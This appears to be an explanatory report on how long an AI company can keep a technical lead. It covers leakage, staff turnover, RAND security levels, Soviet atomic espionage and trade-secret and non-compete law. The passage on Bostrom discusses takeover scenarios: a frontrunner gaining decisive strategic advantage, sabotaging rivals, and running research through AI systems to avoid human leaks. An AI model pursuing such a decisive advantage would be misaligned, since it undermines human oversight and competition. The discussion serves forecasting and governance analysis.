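# How long an AI company can keep a technical lead: trade secrets, staff turnover and independent rediscovery

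## What a lead is and why leakage matters to AI forecasts

A company that improves an AI technique has a lead over its competitors until they have the technique too. Economists have studied how long such leads last in many industries. The question matters especially in AI because some forecasts of the technology's future depend on whether one project could get so far ahead that no other could catch up. That is hard to do if technical knowledge moves quickly between companies.

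If a company finds a training method that halves the computing needed to produce a model of a given quality, it can build a better model than its rivals can for the same money. How long will it be the only company with this advantage?

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running examples through the model, measuring how wrong the outputs are, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Training requires buildings full of specialised chips to do the arithmetic, and people in the field call the amount of arithmetic compute.

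Developers can improve a model by using more compute, or by finding methods that get more out of the compute they have, such as a better network design or a better choice of training data. Finding such methods is called algorithmic progress, and each useful method is an algorithmic insight. Someone who knows an insight can take it to a rival, and a model's weights can be copied as a file. Chips are harder to transfer, so a rival who learned everything the leader knows might still be behind because it lacks hardware.

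Leakage here means any transfer of a company's private technical knowledge to a rival, lawful or not. Staff who leave take what they know to their next employer. Anyone who can query a model can study its answers and even train another model on them. Thieves can take documents or weights, and sometimes the company publishes the work itself. A rival may also find the same method without help. This is called independent rediscovery, and it ends the lead even though nothing has leaked.

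### Months and multiples

People state leads in terms of either time or capability. A lead in time, which equals the follower's lag, is the number of months between the leader reaching some level of capability and the follower reaching it. A lead in capability is the leader's level divided by the follower's on the same day.

If both companies improve at the same steady exponential rate, one converts into the other. Call the doubling time of capability *d* and the lag *L*, both in months. The ratio is then

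*R* = 2^(*L*/*d*), and going the other way, *L* = *d* × log₂ *R*.

If capability doubles every six months, a company with a four-month lead is 2^(4/6), or about 1.6, times as capable as its follower. That ratio is about 1.26 if doubling takes a year, and about 2.5 if it takes three months. So a lead measured in months means little unless we also know how fast the field is moving.

The size of a lead and how long it lasts are separate quantities. The company with the new training method gets twice as much from the same compute. If ordinary progress takes six months to produce the same doubling, the method gives the company a six-month lead. If its rivals learn the method after two months, the company has had a six-month lead for two months, and it keeps only what it built or earned with the method in that time.

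"Capability" here means a measurable quantity, such as the amount of compute that older methods would need to get the same result. Doubling that quantity does not necessarily make a model twice as useful. The formula also assumes that the doubling time is constant, and much of the debate about AI is over what happens if it changes.

### Local progress or shared progress

The question entered AI forecasting through an argument about how fast AI could advance. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI able to improve its own design might go from feeble to overwhelmingly powerful in very little time, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the exchange. They agreed that machine intelligence would matter enormously. They differed most on the chance that a single hand-coded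 system would suddenly become so powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that is looking for investors. It makes tools for making tools, keeps its main improvements to itself, and plans to stay closed until its costs are so low that it can enter most industries and dominate them. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted computer tools to speed up the making of better ones, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have saved it. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If he is right, a company that keeps its work secret loses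 much of what it would have learned from others.

He then listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the second best. Leaks narrow the gap, because competitors copy whatever works. Shared standards narrow it further, because a rival whose designs resemble the leader's can use what leaks. "Lumpy" design, in which quality depends on a few crucial choices, widens the gap because whoever gets them right wins by a lot. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, mainly "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He also noted that competitors are less likely to share information if they think they are racing to be first to a single great prize.

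Hanson was most specific about how long a lead would last in the case of brain emulations, which are software copies of scanned human brains. At the time, he thought they were a likelier route to machine intelligence than hand-written AI. He expected news of one success to draw enormous investment into the race, and he could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. He thought selling the product would risk further leaks, but that the revenue would be too large to turn down.

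Carl Shulman, a guest in the debate, answered that organisations quite commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months. Militaries keep them far longer when the people involved believe in the cause. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, had trouble hiding its work from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with Communism, but it was better at hiding it from Germany. Hanson replied that he was claiming only that human projects leak far more to each other than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees, not that secrets are never kept. Their positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests, since both allow for a leader about a year ahead whose secrets hold for some months. They still disagree about what a project could do in those months.

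Yudkowsky's own case relied less on secrecy. Part of it was that an AI that gets better at improving AI will use each gain to make the next. Another part was that incompatible designs would keep improvements from spreading. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective that scores the two men's predictions some fifteen years on, quotes him as saying that if AI projects have designs with nothing in common, self-improvements "will definitely stay put, not spread". Even a rival that obtained the leader's improvement might be unable to use it. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in most technologies after an early period of wide variety.

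The retrospective agrees with Hanson on this point, and that seems right. Developers have largely settled on neural networks, and on one design in particular, the transformer, so an improvement to it would help with speech, text and images. The retrospective also agrees with Hanson on hardware. Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter much more than compute, but the gains of the 2010s depended on running fairly old methods on far more chips.

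But convergence does weaken another of Hanson's arguments. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded, he said he doubted a sudden leap mainly because the brain seems to consist of many different modules, and the more modules a system has, the less an improvement to any one of them adds to the whole. A method that halves the compute for every transformer is a lumpy advance in Hanson's sense, because it improves every transformer rather than one module. It is as valuable to any rival who gets hold of it as to the company that has it, so leakage matters more than either man allowed in 2008.

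### Bostrom's frontrunner

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) describes a race between projects and asks whether the leader could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. He first considers imitation, which slows the leader and helps the laggards if they can easily copy the leader's ideas.

Bostrom doesn't think a leader's disadvantage must keep growing as the gap widens. A follower who is too far behind may be unable to adopt the leader's newest techniques, for example because they depend on a more advanced platform. A leader with a big enough margin might also be able to stop its own leaks or sabotage its competitors. The first point is in effect Yudkowsky's argument about incompatibility, limited to cases where the gap is already wide. Because of that limit, the standardisation of AI designs doesn't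 refute the point, but the point also doesn't help a leader who is only a few months ahead.

Trade secrets are hard to keep partly because employees have their own interests. Bostrom argues that an AI system that did the research itself would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. Shulman had similarly suggested that a project using emulations could copy a few people whose loyalty it had tested. Hanson doubted this, pointing out that even twins fight. Neither idea helps a company whose human researchers know its methods.

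Even a follower with perfect information about the leader would need time to catch up. Bostrom points out that if two projects have taken different approaches and one turns out to work better, the project using the worse one may need many months to switch, even if it has been watching the leader closely. He roughly estimates that the gap between first and second in six Cold War technology races ranged from one month to five years.

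Whether a lead of months is enough depends on how the pace of progress changes. Bostrom compares rival projects to two cyclists climbing a steep hill, where the gap between them widens once the leader passes the top and speeds up on the way down. In his example, a project needs a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It spends the first nine months reaching what he calls the crossover, the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and completes the transition in the last three. A project with a six-month lead therefore finishes while its rival is still three months short of the crossover.

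One of the book's illustrative equations puts numbers on the effect. Let *I* be the system's capability and *c* the constant effort that people put in from outside, and suppose that further improvement gets easier as capability rises. Then

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*.

Early on, the system contributes negligibly to its own improvement, the equation reduces to d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and Bostrom sets *c* so that capability doubles every 18 months. After the crossover, where *I* = *c*, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 18 months of the crossover. If a second project follows the same curve six months behind, the leader is 2^(6/18), or about 1.26, times as capable as the follower in the early phase. When the leader reaches a thousand times the crossover level, the follower is at a little below four times that level, so the same six-month lag now corresponds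 to a capability ratio of about 260.

Bostrom offers this as an illustration. Taken literally, the equation gives infinite capability at month 18. More importantly for this report, it leaves out leakage, since neither project learns from the other. Readers of the book also objected to this isolation. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of her online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed in the same discussion that very fast change could give someone a decisive advantage, particularly if it took others by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

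### What each side needs

Leaks could keep competing AI projects close together even if some secrets never got out. Companies build on similar designs, so they can use most of what leaks right away. If progress consists largely of many modest improvements, a company that guards a few of its own still depends on the many that others make. It also has to sell its products to pay for chips, and its success shows others that the thing can be done, which Bostrom himself says encourages independent invention. A follower that gets the leader's methods after a short delay stays only that far behind. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo describes roughly this picture, in which growth spreads through "trade and technology stealing", and disputes it.

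A secret can protect a lead without lasting for years if it outlasts the period when the leader's progress is fastest. Rivals need time to learn a method and rebuild their systems around it, and they need the hardware to run it. A leader that foresaw the period of fastest progress could keep its best system off the market, losing revenue, and have the system do more of the research so that fewer people knew how it worked. In Bostrom's example the period lasts three months, well under the time for which Shulman thought organisations commonly keep a technical secret. But the three months are an assumption. If the period lasts three years, the leader has to keep its methods secret that long, despite staff departures, product releases and competitors working on the same problems.

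## What an AI company has to hide and how far it can be contained

A company that wants to stay ahead must protect five kinds of technical asset: model weights, training data, code, algorithmic insights and the skill of its staff. Each would give a rival a different advantage.

Of the things a thief could take, model weights are useful soonest. Anyone who copies the file and has the chips to run it has the finished model, and can adapt it with a little more training and no research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, contrasts this with the theft of an insight, which gives the thief no model but provides a way to build better ones that can be reused for every later generation. Stolen weights therefore close the gap immediately, but it opens again when the leader finishes its next model,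 unless the thief has also learned the leader's methods. The weights can reveal some of those methods.

A rival with copies of the leader's training data and code does not have to gather and clean the data or write the code itself, although the code will probably need changes to run well on the rival's machines. But a rival that has only the files may not know which of the leader's choices mattered, and it will need to know that when its next model requires different choices.

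That knowledge consists of algorithmic insights. Some are used after the main training run, for example to train a finished model further on people's judgements of its answers, and others make a model cheaper or more capable when it runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or nearly three, each year. A company that could withhold a year of such progress would have an advantage equivalent to having almost three times as many chips as its rivals. No company has had that advantage, because the estimate covers the progress of the whole field, much of which researchers published.

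Tacit knowledge is the hardest kind for a rival to copy. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what Soviet atomic spying implies for AI, includes in it research "taste", the sense of which problems are worth attacking. Doctoral students pick this up over years of watching an adviser react to their proposals. A spy can't photograph it, so a rival gets it mainly by hiring people who have it. Nobody knows how much better the leading company's taste is than the second company's. If the two are about equal, the second company would gain little from acquiring the leader's.

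A training recipe is useless to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, unless they sell it to someone who has them. Rivals already close behind the leader therefore gain the most from an insight.

### Six properties of an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how easily an insight gets out: its size, the number of people who need access to it, the medium it exists in, and its observability, meaning how much outsiders can infer from the product. Two more affect its value to whoever obtains it. Transferability is how well the insight works on other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable, which depends on how soon something better replaces it or someone else finds it.

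Some insights fit in a sentence. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a result known as Chinchilla, which amounts to this: for a given amount of compute, train a smaller model on more text than developers had been using. Anyone who hears that has it. Everyone who plans a training run needs to know it, so the company can't restrict it to two or three people, and it exists in conversations and memos as much as in code. Users couldn't easily detect it in a model's answers, though a reader could work it out if the company published the model's size and the amount of training text. It transfers to almost any language model. Its shelf life as a secret was short. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, report that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the result before DeepMind published it. They don't say whether it had leaked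 or whether the other companies had found it for themselves. (The post, from 2026, gives the views of Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.)

At the other extreme, a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Nobody can memorise that much, so a thief has to copy files, which a company can watch for. Many engineers need access to parts of the pipeline, but few need all of it, and outsiders can learn almost nothing about it from the product. A stolen copy would also work badly elsewhere, because the pipeline is built for one company's machines, and it would fall out of date as the original changed. A pipeline is therefore fairly safe as a whole, but it contains dozens of small ideas, and an engineer who worked on it can explain the best of them from memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to match particular defences to particular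 kinds of insight because the same recipe exists at once as code, as documents and as knowledge in people's heads.

Every user can see some of a product's features. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked through a problem at length before it answered. OpenAI had the approach by November 2023 at the latest, about ten months before the release. During that time the idea was as small and as easy to pass on as the Chinchilla result. The launch showed everyone that the approach worked, and restricting access inside OpenAI could not prevent that. The training method was less visible, so it kept some of its value as a secret for longer.

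Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their workshop participants thought the core idea of the transformer, though valuable, was small enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call.

### What the security specialists concluded

Those participants were 20 specialists, and their judgement is the main evidence in the RAND report. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. Participants rated which kinds of attack were feasible for which kinds of attacker, and how well various defences would work. The team compared the two sets of ratings to find where a proposed level of security was too weak or stricter than necessary. It also interviewed eight experts at length and took comments on a draft.

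The report lists 44 ways an outsider could obtain an insight. Of these, 38 come from an earlier RAND report on protecting weights. The other six matter more for insights than for weights, mostly because people can talk about an insight or read it off a screen. The participants worried most about staff who say too much in casual conversation or in a conference talk, staff whom an outsider has recruited, and staff who have left. They judged several routes open even to an amateur with a few days and $1,000, because those routes depend more on the company's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

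By the report's count, four participants worked in security engineering, four in security leadership and three on attacks through human sources, while one had expertise in AI research. People who defend against spies for a living may be more likely than others to expect them. The participants also rated what attackers could do rather than counting past attacks. The study is therefore good evidence that an AI company's insights could leak easily, but much weaker evidence of how often they do.

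### Compartments and what they cost

The basic defence for weights is to keep the file on a few well-guarded servers and never on a laptop. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings that use existing technology to protect models from the most capable states. Ideas can't be locked up in the same way, because researchers still know them when they leave work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartments the central defence. The company divides its insights into separate groups and gives each person access to as few as possible, so that one leak gives a rival only part of what it needs.

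They define five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. Each level includes the measures below it.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources, roughly | Main additions | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Ordinary computer security, no compartments | Slight |
| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Staff share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Slight |
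| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but has access | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff and of transfers | Noticeable |
| 4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment, limits on travel and remote work | Changes how the company works |
| 5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, one compartment per person at the top | Security comes before convenience, with no exceptions |

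Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this by following one request through an imaginary company. The training team has a recipe that reaches a given capability with far less compute than competitors use. A researcher on the data team needs to know how the compute savings depend on the mix of training data.

At level 1 she opens the training team's files and reads the whole recipe, as could any employee or anyone with a stolen password. At level 2 her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary that answers only her question. At level 3 someone with access to the recipe writes a cleaned-up summary and sends it through a channel that records every transfer, and the system raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything. Level 4 adds approval by two people and a hidden mark in her copy so the company can trace it if it turns up elsewhere. At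 level 5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office, two researchers prepare a summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it to her compartment on a physical device.

A question that needed no help at level 1 therefore takes up the time of at least four other people at level 5, as does every follow-up question. This especially hampers AI research, where people often have to combine ideas from several areas. Level 4 also rules out AI coding assistants that don't run locally, and staff at level 5 might have to live on site. Some of these measures take years to set up and may need a government's help, so a company has to start on them before a crisis.

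Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how much the strictest security measures would slow research. Their experts largely agreed that these measures would be very costly but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. That depends partly on the kind of rival the company has. Suppose, for illustration, that security slows research by 10%. A rival that only copies slows down along with the leader, and it falls further behind if secrets now take longer to reach it. A rival that makes its own discoveries at full speed gains 1.2 months on the leader every year. A leading AI company probably has both kinds of rival, so strict compartments would help it stay ahead of the copiers but lose ground to competitors that can make their own discoveries.

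It can also set different levels for different assets. In the report's example, a company aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

### What companies publish

For years, AI companies published many of their best ideas. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, and that same year researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described a technique for training systems from human judgements. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone who had obtained that technique early could have improved every language model they later trained.

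AI companies began disclosing less about their models around 2023. In its GPT-4 technical report that March, OpenAI left out the model's size, the compute used and how it built the training data, citing competition and safety. Outside researchers now have to guess at such numbers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) wanted to compare the efficiency of AI developers in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, but the only source they knew of for the size and training data of large proprietary models was a website's estimates.

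Companies still publish a good deal about what their models can do and how they are supposed to behave, but much less about how they train them. Shlegeris gives the example of character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Companies describe the result they want, but outsiders know very little about how the leading ones produce it. He also notes that Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model a month after its staff began using it, when the company had no plans to release it. Rivals learn from such results that a capability is possible, but not how to achieve it.

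Keeping an insight secret protects it only if other companies keep it secret too. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, reveal a lot about their training methods, though they withhold some details, such as the exact mix of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a long technical report on its V3 model, including the $5.6 million cost of the final training run, which excluded the earlier research. If another company has kept a method secret and DeepSeek describes an equivalent one, the method stops being an advantage the day DeepSeek publishes.

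### How much there is to steal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the leading American companies guarded their key secrets very badly. Thousands of people had access to them, with little vetting or separation, and researchers talked about them at parties in San Francisco. He thought the secrets were becoming far more valuable because the companies had stopped publishing and were working on what would come after training larger models on more text. He estimated that the secrets could give an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times the compute, and he expected the important breakthroughs to reach China within one or two years. He thought companies could protect them, because only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, and trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour.

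Shlegeris doubts that the companies have "that much secret sauce". He estimates that taking a job at a leading company would be as useful to him as knowing now everything he would otherwise know about 2.5 months later. This is close to the median answer of the company staff he had asked. He thinks algorithms have historically been the least important part of what insiders know. His main evidence is that open-weight models aren't far behind the best closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data.

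The 2.5 months reflects what would help Shlegeris make AI safe, not the size of a company's lead. A trick that saves a company a billion dollars in chips might be of no use to him. He also hears a lot of gossip, so the figure leaves out secrets that have already leaked to him. He concedes that many open-weight models probably learned from the outputs of closed ones (distillation), in which case their developers are further behind in methods than the models' performance suggests. One commenter on the post had the impression that companies had kept many secrets from the public, and that much more information passes between the companies than from them to open-weight developers, but couldn't reconcile this with the small gap between open and closed models.

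Aschenbrenner and Shlegeris disagree less than they appear to. If secrets move between companies as freely as Aschenbrenner said, each company will hold few that the others lack, which is roughly what Shlegeris reports. They do differ over how much the remaining secrets are worth, and Mertens and colleagues partly test this.

They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and an estimate of its training compute. If *y* is the score as a fraction and *c* the compute, they fit

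ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *c* + *period* + *company* + *remainder*.

The period term measures progress that all developers share, the company term measures a developer's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to one model. An effect of size *e* is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(*e*/*b*), with *b* estimated at about 0.79. The period effect of 0.69 for the last part of the sample is therefore equivalent to about 7.5 times the compute. Microsoft's company effect of 1.41 is equivalent to about 61 times the compute of a typical small developer.

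Most of the effect of companies' secret techniques shows up in small, cheap models. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. The best model at the end of their sample, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used roughly 5,000 times the compute of the best one at the start, Meta's Llama 2 70B. That increase alone would more than account for the improvement. The difference between the two company-specific effects was equivalent to a little more than doubling compute.

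The estimates for the leading companies are also very uncertain. OpenAI's company effect corresponds to about a tenfold advantage over small developers, but its standard error is nearly as large as the effect, so the true advantage could be zero. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI. The company effect also includes the benefits of good data and help from other models, so it doesn't measure secret methods alone.

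A bigger problem for judging leads is that the company term stays fixed for the whole period. If a company had a secret for six months before everyone else learned it, the benefit would appear partly as a quirk of one release and partly as shared progress. The study also leaves out reasoning models such as o1, which came from the kind of new method Aschenbrenner had in mind. On the evidence up to early 2025, Shlegeris seems closer to the truth about conventional models: no leading company had a lasting advantage in methods comparable to the growth in compute. We can't infer much from this about secrets that are valuable for less than a year, and o1 shows that there was at least one.

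Shlegeris doesn't expect the present situation to last. Competition now pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them. A company that was confident of its lead and whose own AI systems were speeding up its research would be under less pressure to release anything. The gossip might also stop.

### The atomic bomb as a test of secrecy

The Manhattan Project should have been able to keep a technical secret if any organisation could, because it had the powers of a state at war and a spy risked decades in prison or execution. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on the work of the historian Alex Wellerstein, who distinguishes three aims in the project's security: to keep the secret from Germany and its allies, to keep it from wartime allies such as the Soviet Union, and to prevent most of the project's own scientists, the public and Congress from seeing the whole. The project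 largely achieved the first and third aims but failed at the second.

Part of the reason is that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried more about Congress discovering the budget than about Soviet agents. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job of catching spies but were hostile to each other. The project also couldn't be choosy about talent, so it employed the Communist sympathisers whom Shulman blamed for its leaks. The two most important spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who was 19 when he offered his services, were physicists who acted mainly from conviction. Dividing a project into compartments gives little protection against people whose work requires access to the important ones. Spies made up fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees, yet they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

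The Soviet Union received the design of the plutonium bomb from two spies, and each copy was evidence that the other wasn't a deception. Spies also supplied methods for separating uranium, plans of the plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and small physical samples. The bomb design also undermined the American policy of restricting the Soviet Union's access to uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-quality ore, which made a simple uranium bomb slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to build. The Soviet Union's poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium, but a plutonium bomb needs a much more difficult design, which the spies had provided. A policy of denying a country AI chips could fail in a similar way if that country obtained methods that need fewer of them.

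Much of the rest was public. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government released an official history known as the Smyth Report. Officials thought citizens of a democracy ought to know about the bomb, and that the Soviet Union would soon find out most of what the report contained anyway. They also wanted a clear line between what former employees could and couldn't discuss. The report left out the most technical details, but it revealed the scale of the effort and hinted at which approaches worked. Soviet managers used it as a checklist and a textbook for thousands of new engineers. Groves had thought the secret lay in the advanced details. His critics thought the general outline would save a competitor more time, and the historian Michael Gordin judges that they were closer to the truth.

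The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, thinks it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which would mean that spying saved two or three years. Gordin isn't sure it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen material so laboriously that the checking may have taken as long as original work. He agrees, though, that the material removed a lot of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* is closer to Holloway's view, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but it treats his figure as an informed guess. That seems reasonable, particularly since Holloway also stresses how advanced Soviet physics already was, and a weaker programme would have got less from the same documents.

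By Holloway's figures, one of the most damaging leaks in the history of technology cut the Soviet lag in building the bomb from six or seven years to four. The leak didn't save more time partly because most of the work was producing the uranium or plutonium, and a country with the designs still had to build the plants. An AI company that obtains a rival's methods also needs chips, but a close competitor already has many of them. It could make up a larger share of its lag than the Soviet Union did, and do so sooner.

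## What trade-secret law and employment contracts can stop

A rival with the chips to use a leaked method may still break the law by using it. American trade-secret law lets the owner of a secret sue whoever took it, and some employment contracts temporarily bar people who know the secret from working for rivals. In practice, the law protects files much better than what people remember. Contracts that bar work for rivals could protect that knowledge, but they are void in California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based.

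### What the owner has to prove

The main federal trade-secret law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. To win under it, a company must prove three things.

A company must first have a secret. Almost any technical information can qualify, including methods and code, whether or not anyone has written it down. But it must be valuable because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and couldn't readily discover it by proper means. The Chinchilla result lost any protection the day DeepMind published it, and might have been hard to protect even before that, since people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it. The owner must prove that its information meets this requirement. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, threw out a $40 million verdict because the trial judge had told the jury that the defendant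 must prove the secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*.

The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) advises AI companies to give staff only the data and code their jobs require. When someone leaves, the company should recover their devices, check the logs and get a sworn statement that they have kept nothing. These measures are close to the second and third of RAND's five security levels, so the law doesn't require security near the highest level. Still, if a company's researchers discuss its methods at parties, as Aschenbrenner said they did, a defendant can argue that the measures weren't reasonable.

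Finally, the owner must prove misappropriation, which means wrongful acquisition, disclosure or use. Acquiring a secret is wrongful if the person knows, or has reason to know, that someone got it by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, spying, breaking a duty of secrecy and inducing someone else to do so. Disclosing or using a secret without consent is wrongful if the person has reason to know that it came through improper means or from someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. A company can therefore be liable for using a method that its new engineer was bound to keep secret, if it had reason to know of that duty.

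Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful, because Congress expressly excluded both from "improper means". If a rival works out from o1's behaviour how OpenAI trained it, or finds the same method in its own laboratory, the rival may use, sell or publish it. But the rival must actually have done the work. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* advises prosecutors that a defendant who took a secret can't defend himself by arguing that he could have reverse-engineered it. How courts will treat distillation is unsettled, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*.

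An owner who wins can get damages, which a court may triple if the theft was wilful and malicious, and an injunction (an order to stop). But an injunction under the Act can't prevent someone from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation "and not merely on the information the person knows".

### Four ways to restrain a departing researcher

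When a researcher who knows her company's best training recipe accepts a job at a rival, her employer's legal options depend on what she signed and where she works.

A non-disclosure agreement lets a departing employee start her new job at once but forbids her to reveal her old employer's recipe. It can last as long as the secret does, and it creates the duty of secrecy that a trade-secret claim against her new employer would depend on. But her old employer will probably never find out if she explains the recipe in a meeting, or merely steers her new colleagues away from an experiment she knows will fail.

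A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a rival, usually for between a few months and two years after she leaves. It is much easier to police because the old employer only has to show where she works. She could still talk to friends at the rival in the meantime, but she couldn't work alongside its engineers to fix a training run. When the clause expires, she can join the rival, and she will still remember things that are secret.

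During a paid notice period, often called garden leave, someone who has resigned remains an employee on full pay, but the company cuts off her access and tells her to stay at home. This limits leakage about as much as a non-compete does, and courts accept it more readily because she keeps her income.

Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a company in some states can ask a court to keep a former employee out of a new job, even if no contract forbids it, on the ground that she couldn't do the job without drawing on the company's secrets. In the best-known case, a federal court in 1994 kept a PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker, a competitor, for about five months, and an appeals court upheld the order in 1995. AI companies would find the doctrine very useful, since nobody can plan a training run while ignoring everything she learned from the last one. But the same reasoning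 would apply to nearly every experienced researcher in the field.

### California, Britain and the failed federal ban

California has refused to enforce non-competes since the nineteenth century, under what is now section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code. Since January 2024, employees there have also been able to sue over these clauses, even ones signed in another state, and employers have had to tell staff that the clauses are void.

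California's courts also won't let an employer block a move by arguing that the employee would inevitably disclose its secrets. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a lock maker tried to keep a sales executive from working for a competitor. The appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure argument because it would give the employer a non-compete that the employee had never agreed to and that the state wouldn't have enforced if he had. So a researcher can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. Economists have linked this freedom to engineers moving more often between the state's technology companies. A former employer can still enforce a non-disclosure agreement or sue over trade secrets.

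British law is more favourable to employers. Courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court upheld a six-month clause binding an executive recruiter, after striking out a few words that made it too broad. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had put some of its British AI staff under six-month non-competes and some senior researchers under year-long ones, while continuing to pay them.

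A researcher who returns to work after a year-long non-compete will find that much of what she knew has been published or overtaken. The British government began consulting in November 2025 on whether to limit or ban non-competes. California's statute on non-competes also covers contracts signed elsewhere, so a British court and a Californian one might disagree about whether a DeepMind researcher can take a job in San Francisco.

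The United States nearly adopted California's ban on non-competes nationwide. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule banning almost all of them. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, ruling that the commission had no power to make it. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 and said it would challenge individual companies' clauses instead. Non-competes therefore remain governed by state law, and a company that wants to bind its researchers has a reason to put its laboratory outside California. Few of the leading companies have moved, presumably because the researchers are in California.

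### xAI v. OpenAI

The most direct test of trade-secret law between leading AI companies began on 24 September 2025, when Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI in quick succession that summer, nearly all of them for OpenAI. xAI accused OpenAI of organising the departures to get xAI's secrets.

xAI's most serious allegations were that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code to his own device. Both had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The allegations about the other employees were weaker. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes two who kept work chats on their own devices, one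 who tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres after joining OpenAI, and two whom xAI didn't accuse of taking anything.

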